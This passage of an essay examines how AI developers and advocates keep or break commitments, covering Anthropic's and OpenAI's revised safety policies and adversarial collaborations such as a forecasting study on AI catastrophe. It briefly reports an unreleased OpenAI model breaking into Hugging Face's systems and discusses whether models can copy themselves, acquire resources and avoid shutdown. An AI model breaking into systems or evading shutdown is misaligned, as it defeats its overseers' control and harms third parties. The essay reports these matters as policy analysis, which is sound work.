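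Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board's members. Under the first version, Anthropic expected to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this exception, so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

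The company replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched |
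| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry, not promised |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic must write a case that it has made the risks acceptable | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |
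| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong enough to persuade others that the risk was high. Politicians had also turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some planned protections might be impossible for one company alone, because a RAND report had found the strictest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

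Another of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise, according to Williams and Freund, was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. But this is a better argument for letting an outsider decide than for dropping the promise. An outsider would have faced the same ambiguous tests, but would not have lost revenue by ruling that a model had crossed the threshold.

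People still dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund note that the escape clause had made every commitment conditional in principle, but that many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples of staff encouraging that belief. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, accused him of not having read it and quoted the pause sentence. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

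Williams and Freund concluded that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't follow. Mowshowitz also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it mattered, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that the company should lose trust for breaking it. Both judgments seem right. The pledge was weak from the start by the standards in the first table, since Anthropic judged its own compliance, its board could rewrite the terms, and a breach would harm only its reputation. Anyone could have learned this from the text in 2023, but Anthropic's employees talked as if the pledge were much stronger.

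In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by then, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

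The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The price may have risen for other reasons, but if investors were rewarding the delay, it wasn't much of a sacrifice. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week pause that the company can end whenever it likes probably doesn't meet that condition.

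### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities, to state openly that it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

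An opponent can at least see from this clause what would release OpenAI from its promise, but OpenAI doesn't need any outsider to agree that the conditions hold. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of its safety staff, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The clause also ties the promise to the least careful competitor. If that competitor releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own substantially and still be the more protective of the two.

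In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also concluded that its upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It paused two weeks of training, put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, and began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold.

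OpenAI did stop work at some disadvantage to itself, which counts in its favor. But it was rewriting the rules just as they came to apply to a model, and outsiders can't tell whether a new standard is better or just more convenient while the company both sets it and judges its own compliance. They also can't easily check who judges compliance. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

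### Apple and the promises a company can't make for a government

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would review an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that the same system could search for any image added to the list, such as a protest poster or a banned cartoon.

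Apple replied that if governments demanded that it scan for other images, it would "refuse any such demands". It also made two commitments that were easier to check, to use only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organizations in at least two countries and to publish a code that let researchers confirm that every phone had the same list. These safeguards would have made secret tampering harder, but they didn't satisfy the critics, who doubted that any company could hold out against a law. Apple postponed the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, an Apple executive made roughly the critics' argument, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

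The British government applied such pressure in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The law barred Apple from revealing the order, but The Washington Post reported it in February. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users rather than build a way in. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

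As far as the public can tell, Apple kept its word and refused, but British users lost the protection anyway. If the photo scanning had gone ahead, officials could have tried to change the list by a similar secret order. So the critics were right to focus on what a government could force Apple to do more than on whether Apple was sincere.

Advocates for AI rules face the same limit when developers ask whether a law will later reach small models. They can promise only their own conduct. For example, they can promise to testify against any attempt to lower the threshold, and back the promise with a deposit that they forfeit if they break it.

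### A German contract and two changes of law

Legislators can undo even a signed agreement, as happened in Germany. In June 2000 the government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the country's four main nuclear operators to phase out nuclear power. Each reactor received a quota for the electricity it could still produce, based on a life of about 32 years, and the companies dropped some of their lawsuits. Parliament put the deal into law in 2002, but the Christian Democrats had opposed it and said they would reverse it.

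They did so in the autumn of 2010, when Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened five months later, and by the end of June 2011 the same parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

When parliament broke the deal in 2010, anti-nuclear campaigners had no legal claim, since they hadn't signed the agreement and the new law took away nothing they owned. When parliament reversed itself in 2011, the companies sued. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the state owed them compensation for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension and for quotas they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. The court gave stronger protection to the quotas negotiated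 in the original deal, some of which had settled a lawsuit, than to the extra ones parliament had granted in 2010.

Congress broke its own bargain in a similar way when it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for nuclear waste. Neither party to a dispute can easily cancel a statute alone, but a newly elected government can repeal it. A statutory promise is more likely to last if its backers bring the main opposition party into the agreement, which the German government failed to do.

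Advocates should also make sure that whoever relies on the promise can go to court. An open-model developer could ask for a clause that keeps the exemption for every model published before a change in the law, with a right to sue for losses if legislators remove it. The safety camp gives up little by agreeing, because nobody can recall a published model. The safety camp could also end up in the same position as the campaigners in 2010. If a legislature repeals a testing requirement, no safety group will have lost any property, so none will be able to sue unless the law gives it standing.

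### Why one breach outweighs years of good conduct

For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students to imagine living near a large nuclear plant and rate how much each of 45 invented news items about its management would raise or lower their trust. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, moved the ratings much more than good news, such as a year without problems. Only one item raised trust strongly, and it described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut down the plant.

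Slovic gave several explanations. A lie or an accident is a definite event that journalists can report, while good management usually produces no event to report. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. People who distrust an organization avoid contact with it, so they never see evidence that would change their minds.

The students rated headlines rather than managers they knew. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) later found that people who already trusted the nuclear industry interpreted both good and bad news more favorably than people who didn't. Organized opponents start with little trust, so they will probably put the worst interpretation on a broken promise.

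An inaccurate statistic hurt the FBI in the dispute over encryption. For years it had argued that locked phones were stopping its investigations and that companies should give police a way in. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that in the previous year agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices they had legal authority to open. That May the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and that one internal estimate was about 1,200. If that estimate was right, Wray's figure was more than six times too high.

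The FBI blamed programming errors that had counted the same phones repeatedly across three databases. There is no proof that anyone inflated the number on purpose, and even 1,200 locked phones would be a real obstacle. But the FBI had known of the error for about a month when a newspaper revealed it to the public. More than a year later, critics were still asking for the new count the FBI had promised. Defenders of encryption could now respond to any FBI statistic by citing this error.

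### What repairs trust

An apology works better for some failures than for others. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants watched a videotaped job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In one version she had misunderstood the tax code, and in another she had deliberately broken the rules to please the client. Participants trusted her more if she apologized for the mistake than if she denied it. Denial worked better when the breach was deliberate, apparently because people read an admission of dishonesty as proof of a lasting trait.

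Advocates should not deny a dishonest act they committed, because a false denial is bad faith even if it improves their ratings. In a second experiment, trust also recovered better after an apology than after a denial when later evidence showed that the accused was guilty. Organized opponents look for such evidence and often find it, as they did in Folta's emails.

The results help explain why Anthropic and its critics describe the same event differently. Anthropic presented the policy change as a misjudgment about politics and testing, which is a failure of competence. Mowshowitz doubts that the company misled people by accident, and misleading them deliberately would be a failure of integrity. Even a sincere apology will do less good with people who agree with him.

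Actions can rebuild trust if there was no deception. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), people played repeated rounds of a game in which they chose how much money to hand to a partner, who could share the gains or keep everything. The partner first behaved selfishly and then returned money reliably. Trust recovered as the good behavior continued, and faster if the partner had promised to change. When the partner had also lied about their intentions, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of fair behavior. The game lasted minutes and the stakes were a few dollars, so it can't show what years of good conduct would do.

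Explaining a reform can raise trust, but it can also make people trust earlier work less. Many published findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the studies. Researchers in Germany showed 390 people one of two videos explaining these failures. One video also described reforms, such as registering a study's plan in advance and sharing the data. On a seven-point scale, people who heard about the reforms had slightly more trust in psychologists (5.2 against 5.0) and current findings (5.3 against 5.0), but much less in older findings (3.7 against 4.4). In earlier experiments, short written accounts of reforms hadn't raised trust. An advocate who fixes a bad forecasting method should therefore expect people to trust its old forecasts less, and should give a full explanation instead of a press release.

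### After breaking a promise

Sometimes an honest advocate has to break a promise. Suppose Lakeshore, the invented safety group, promised in 2026 not to support lowering a bill's exemption threshold for open models before 2030, and left $200,000 with a community foundation as a guarantee. In 2028 it becomes convinced that models below the threshold can help people build biological weapons. If it had tied the promise to a test result agreed in advance, it could now follow the result. Since it didn't, it has to choose between keeping its promise and doing what it thinks is right.

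Lakeshore should announce the breach before it lobbies and before anyone else finds out. It should first call the open-model groups that relied on the promise, and later that day publish a statement that uses the word "breaking". Anthropic earned credit even from Mowshowitz for announcing its change early, but an organization loses some of that credit if it calls a broken promise an update.

The statement should also say whom the broken promise harmed and how. It should not apologize for "any confusion," because that blames the people who believed the promise. Perhaps three small developers stopped opposing the bill because of the promise and now face rules they could have fought. Lakeshore should say so, release the $200,000 without waiting for a ruling, and offer to support an amendment that protects the models those developers have already published.

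Finally, Lakeshore should let someone else decide whether the evidence justifies a lower threshold. It could have three biosecurity experts decide, let the open-model groups choose two of them, and agree in writing to drop its campaign if the experts say no. The offer would be credible because Lakeshore could lose. Slovic's students responded most strongly to the same kind of arrangement, a local board that could close the plant.

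Anthropic has taken some steps toward enforceable promises. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers, according to its version history (Anthropic 2026). It has also begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, according to Amodei's November essay. These outside reviewers and evaluators can embarrass Anthropic, but its board can still change the policy after only consulting the trust. Williams and Freund also suggested firmer promises that Anthropic could keep without its rivals' cooperation, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

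The next promise should be small enough to keep within months, because a second sweeping one will sound like the first. One of Anthropic's non-binding goals is a useful example. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, a system that matches hundreds of outside testers at finding weaknesses in Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards. It reported finishing in October 2026, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A skeptic will discount this because Anthropic graded the result itself, and could ask that one of the outside testers grade the next one.

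## Running an adversarial collaboration

A skeptic who grades a company's test may still object that the company chose the test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results design a study together, run it, and publish it under all their names. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method because he was frustrated by scholarly debates in which, as *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* recounts, he saw opponents talk past each other and cite whatever evidence suited them.

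Adversarial collaboration suits parts of the AI dispute. Whether broad access to powerful models mainly helps defenders or attackers, for example, is partly a question of fact, but neither camp would accept a study that the other ran alone.

### Kahneman's rules

Kahneman tried the method on one of his own disputes. Given a description of a woman who sounds like a political activist, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, claimed that people stop making the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 such women fit each category. He also suspected that people misread the word "and", and proposed two clearer wordings. Kahneman agreed with Hertwig's prediction for one wording but not the other.

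Barbara Mellers served as arbiter between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported that asking about frequencies did not by itself eliminate the conjunction effect, whatever the wording. When they also removed the unrelated filler items, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman each found some support in the data, and they published their different interpretations in the same article.

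The article ends with a suggested protocol, which an advocacy group can follow with few changes.

The group first needs a partner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects, and "choose your adversary wisely" was among their most common advice. For a policy dispute, a good partner has made a specific factual claim, has the respect of their own camp, and could be proved wrong without losing their job. That rules out most lobbyists, so an engineer or academic they cite is a better choice.

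Next the two sides pick a referee they both trust. Under the 2001 protocol, the referee controls the data, settles disagreements about procedure, and may publish with only one side if the other walks away. Otherwise, a party that dislikes the result could block publication by refusing to sign. The money should come from both sides equally or from a funder with no position in the dispute, and the funder should have no right to review the results.

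Each side then writes down the result it expects, the result that would change its mind at least somewhat, and how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The referee keeps these statements, since people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. The partners agree on the test and preregister it by posting the full plan publicly before collecting any data.

Kahneman and his colleagues advised participants to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. People who dislike a result quickly think of reasons why the test was flawed, so the protocol lets each side propose one more experiment. It also sets deadlines, because delays cause conflict. Everyone commits to a joint article before seeing any results. If the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand. Kahneman told Big Think that even friends should agree to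 write up results "in two voices".

### A sample agreement

Suppose Lakeshore, the invented safety group, disagrees about biological weapons with Juniper, an invented nonprofit that publishes open models. They might sign the following agreement.

| Term | What the two groups agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Does an open-weight model without its refusals help untrained people do laboratory work better than the internet alone? |
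| Test | 400 volunteers try a harmless procedure that takes skills a weapon-maker would need. Half use the model and the internet, and half use only the internet. |
| Lakeshore's prediction | 30% succeed with the model and 10% without it, a gap of 20 points. |
| Juniper's prediction | 12% succeed with the model and 10% without it, a gap of 2 points. |
| If the gap is 15 points or more | Juniper publicly accepts that such models help attackers, and supports testing before release for models at least this capable. |
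| If the gap is 6 points or less | Lakeshore stops citing this danger for models of this capability, and supports exempting them. |
| If the gap falls in between | Each group may propose one follow-up study within three months. |
| Referee | A biostatistician whom both groups chose. Her team removes the model's refusals, holds the data, and can publish if either group withdraws. |
| Money | Each group pays half of the $600,000 cost into an account the referee controls. |
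| Publication | A joint paper within three months of the last result, with up to 1,000 words of separate comment from each group. |

The study needs enough volunteers to produce a meaningful result. With 200 people in each half, the measured gap has about a nine in ten chance of reaching 15 points if Lakeshore's prediction is right, and about the same chance of being 6 points or less if Juniper's is right. With 50 in each half, those chances would fall to about three in four. A group that insists on a small, cheap study may be hoping for an inconclusive result.

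The agreement also has to cover what the groups actually disagree about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint test of several theories of consciousness, describes how designers looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing something peripheral to all of them. Lakeshore and Juniper might similarly choose a multiple-choice biology exam because it is easy to score. If Juniper lost, it could fairly say that passing exams isn't the same as making a weapon.

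The result covers one model at one point in time, so Juniper can't cite a small gap as proof that next year's models will be safe. Turning the result into a legal rule is a separate task.

### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Some of the opponents' doubts are hard to test with experiments. For example, the critic who feared that a regulator "could move the thresholds" was making a claim about future politics. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a procedure for such disputes. McQueen and Müller work on philosophy and the foundations of physics, but they say the disputed claim could also be a policy proposal.

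One person defends the claim and the other criticizes it. Suppose Juniper claims that any threshold an agency can change will eventually cover small developers.

1. The two identify the claim's weak points and agree on what reasoning or evidence would shift their views. They might settle on a list of past laws with adjustable thresholds.
2. Lakeshore, the critic, writes the strongest version of Juniper's claim in its own words, and Juniper corrects it. Lakeshore also practices defending the claim to other people.
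3. Lakeshore develops objections, and Juniper checks that each one addresses the version they agreed on. One objection might be that legislators fixed some thresholds in law and agencies left them alone.
4. Juniper answers with the arguments it has already published. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. The collaboration succeeds if Lakeshore concedes that Juniper has met an objection with a new and non-obvious argument, or if Juniper concedes that its claim needs revision. Juniper might narrow its claim to thresholds that an agency can lower without a vote.

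The procedure is easier to accept because neither side has to surrender, but this also makes it easier to fake, since a party can offer a trivial revision and call it a concession. McQueen and Müller make a neutral mediator optional. Political opponents should make one compulsory and let the mediator decide whether a concession is real. The template is nearly untried. McQueen and Müller drew it from two of their own projects, in which they took turns as advocate and critic and neither had a law or a salary that depended on the outcome.

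### Twenty-two people and the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the largest published adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it at length, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction contests, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and met every two weeks in one-on-one video calls, usually with a moderator. In the calls, each had to summarize the other's view and look for cruxes, meaning questions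 whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

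| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| US law requires testing of AI systems before release by 2030 | 80% | 10% |

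Eight weeks of argument barely changed anyone's forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. Five skeptics deliberately raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the form the other side gave them. The skeptics thought that killing everyone is hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong in turn, while the concerned participants thought that survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics also wanted real-world demonstrations and put less trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

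The two groups were much closer on the thousand-year question because the skeptics also expected trouble, only later. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing most of humanity. An advocate may therefore be wasting effort trying to raise an opponent's forecast if the opponent would already accept a precaution at the lower figure.

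The study was less neutral than it could have been. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded it. The researchers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from the funder's staff, then looked more widely. The staff also recommended some of the skeptics' reading, and an expert from the organization took part in the question-and-answer sessions.

A critic who already believes that one donor controls the safety camp could say that the donor chose who represented its side and what its opponents read. That arrangement would, if anything, have pushed the skeptics toward the donor's view, and they hardly moved, so it probably didn't produce the main result. But if the skeptics' median had jumped to 5%, the open-model camp would not have believed it. The donor's staff should have stayed out of recruitment, and the skeptics should have approved the reading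 list.

The researchers also selected participants for holding views far apart, so they weren't a cross-section of either camp. The question was about catastrophe rather than open models or regulation, and no chip-maker, startup founder or lobbyist had to accept anything.

### How much one answer can change

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. To rank them, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information, a measure of how much a person should expect a question's answer to change their belief. A startling event that almost certainly won't happen has little value by this measure, as does a likely event that wouldn't change the person's belief.

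Their example is a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance that some hopeful event will happen by 2030. If it does, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the starting point:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%.

A participant's possible forecast changes have to average out to zero when weighted by their probabilities, because anyone who expects to become less worried on average should be less worried already. The event would lower the forecast by 18.8 points and its absence would raise it by 4.7, so the participant should expect it to move by an average of 7.5 points in one direction or the other.

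Most of the participant's uncertainty would remain after learning the answer. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where a coin toss has 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The participant's current forecast of 25% has 0.81 bits. There is a 20% chance that the answer would move the forecast to 6.2%, which has 0.34 bits, and an 80% chance that it would move it to 29.7%, which has 0.88. The expected uncertainty afterward is therefore 20% × 0.34 + 80% × 0.88, or about 0.77 bits. Learning the answer would remove 0.04 of the original 0.81 bits, or about 5%. For half of the concerned participants, the most valuable question the study asked them removed no larger a share of their uncertainty.

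A good crux for one person may not narrow the disagreement between two people. The question that best narrowed it was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the answers of a typical pair they called Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

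| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two start 22.7 points apart. If the testers find these abilities, the gap widens to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. The researchers blended the pair's own estimates to get a 22% chance that the testers find the abilities, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. Resolving the crux would therefore close the gap by about 1 point on average. On the researchers' own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

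An advocate should expect this kind of result. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So when people disagree this strongly, they can't both expect one finding to bring their estimates together. A more realistic goal is to agree on which finding would matter and how to recognize it.

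Writing criteria that would settle a dispute is hard. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that one of the listed criteria was much harder to meet than the others for frontier models, which need specialized hardware. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 would not settle the question by itself either, because the wording requires testers to find all three abilities.

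The most valuable question in the ranking for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried. Among questions resolving by 2030, concerned participants would learn most if well-known AI safety researchers became less worried, but that news would not change the median skeptic's view at all. An advocate who wants to reach the other camp should therefore try to persuade someone that camp already trusts. Publicizing a convert to one's own side won't help much unless the convert's former allies still respect them.

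Neither group's median forecast depended on whether the US government would require testing before release. This doesn't mean that testing is useless, because participants were asked what they would infer about the risk from news of such a law, and a law might signal both better safeguards and more alarming models.

People are also poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said policy news would matter little, but three of them later cited it as their reason for lowering their forecasts. When asked for a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said two deadly AI incidents, the second worse than the first, would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When these participants spent about an hour on almost the same question, their median answer was 17%, lower than their forecast if the incidents never happened. An advocate should give a partner more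 than one meeting to decide what evidence would count against the partner's view.

### What participants and onlookers think

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman concluded that "People don't change their minds." Isch and colleagues questioned scholars from 13 projects, who were a little more hopeful. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

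No scholar said that the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed position enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine only in particular circumstances. Most reported little or no conflict, and most thought the work was better than their other research. They also found it harder, mainly because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method before starting.

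These opinions come from people who had finished, or nearly finished, a joint project. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The researchers also relied on scholars' own accounts of their beliefs and did not measure those beliefs before and after the project.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did record beliefs in a newer study, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). They worked with two camps of researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display. A language model sorted the competing claims and suggested experiments, and the researchers refined and preregistered two of them. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The team had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the AI improved on a conventional collaboration.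 In a dispute about AI companies, the choice of model would cause suspicion. Lakeshore and Juniper could run the same sorting task on one closed and one open model and have the referee compare the results.

No study has shown that adversarial collaboration makes opponents trust each other more. The closest evidence from Rosenberg and colleagues is a survey taken at the end of the collaboration. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Nobody asked the same question at the start, so the figures can't show whether trust rose.

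Evidence about the public is also indirect. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) presents the method as a way to help repair trust in science. In the closest large experiment, *Credibility of Science*, Waldauf, Dreber and colleagues (2026) showed more than 7,500 people in seven countries one of three versions of a similar finding, which came from a small study by a single team, a study with many participants, or 21 teams working independently. People found both larger studies more credible than the small one, with no significant difference between the two. The 21 teams had no stated disagreement with one another, so the experiment can't show whether people give extra credit to a study that opponents ran together. The results do suggest that ordinary readers care about the amount of data at least as much as about who collected it.

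A joint study can make relations worse. McQueen and Müller describe COGITATE, which tests rival theories of consciousness, as the largest adversarial collaboration so far. After the team presented early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called one of the theories pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory. Activists on either side of the AI dispute might similarly accuse the partners of giving respectability to people who don't deserve it. The partners should tell their own allies about the project before they announce it.

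The case for adversarial collaboration as a signal therefore rests mostly on the separating condition. A group that knows its claims are false would be reluctant to let an opponent help design the test, give a referee the data, and agree to publish whatever the result. Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories avoid these projects for that reason. The signal is strong only if an unfavorable result would harm the group, as it would harm Lakeshore and Juniper. Sincere and insincere groups alike can safely join a vague project with no stated consequences.

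### Working across the camps without a test

Opponents have also written texts together, which takes less time and usually commits them to less. The most instructive example comes from the dispute over encryption, where the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Princeton University brought together former officials, computer scientists and civil liberties advocates. The group included Jim Baker, once the FBI's top lawyer, and Susan Landau, a leading critic of the FBI's demands.

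Their 2019 paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*, rejected two extreme positions: that nobody should look for ways to give police access to encrypted data, and that police can't protect the public without access to all of it. The group found no promising way to give police more access to messages in transit. It thought that data stored on phones the police had already seized offered the best chance of a constructive debate. It set conditions for any proposal, including that a tool for opening one phone must not make other people's phones less secure. It didn't endorse any proposal or promise that a good one existed.

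Narrowing the question this way gave both sides something. Defenders of encryption won the argument about messages, and police got a discussion about phones. Weeks later Baker, who had led the FBI's legal fight with Apple over a locked phone in 2016, wrote an essay urging law enforcement officials to embrace encryption. Nobody can say how much, if at all, the group changed his mind. But the agreement didn't bind anyone outside the group. In June 2020 three Republican senators introduced a bill that would have required access to messages in transit as well as data on phones. A group like this would have more effect if its members promised in advance to oppose, publicly and by name, any bill that ignored their agreement.

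In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, wrote an article for TIME with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed California's main AI safety bill. They still disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how much to regulate it, but they jointly proposed that leading companies disclose major new capabilities, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and publish their arguments that the models are safe. They also asked for whistleblower protections.

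These measures suited both writers because people who expect a catastrophe want the public to see it coming, while skeptics want evidence before supporting stricter rules. Each writer also made a small concession. Ball accepted new legal duties for AI companies, and Kokotajlo endorsed a proposal that would not stop a dangerous model. A joint proposal also avoids some reactive devaluation, because readers in either camp can't dismiss it as the other side's idea.

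Kokotajlo did something similar in November 2025. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with co-authors, is a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. In the magazine Asterisk, members of the two teams published a list of points they agreed on: that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported transparency, outside audits, and more government expertise.

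Their most useful agreements were conditional. Both teams thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that could do almost everything humans can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. What had looked like a clash of worldviews became a disagreement about timing, which events will help settle. But neither team said in the text what it would do if its forecast failed. Both teams also consist of writers and researchers, and a company with a model to sell might find it harder to sign the same list.

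Joint research can go further than a joint text because it produces something neither camp had before. In August 2025 EleutherAI, which has published open models for years, released *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. The study describes training open models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which text about dangerous biology had been removed. Unlike a model that has only learned to refuse dangerous requests, these models never learned much of the dangerous material.

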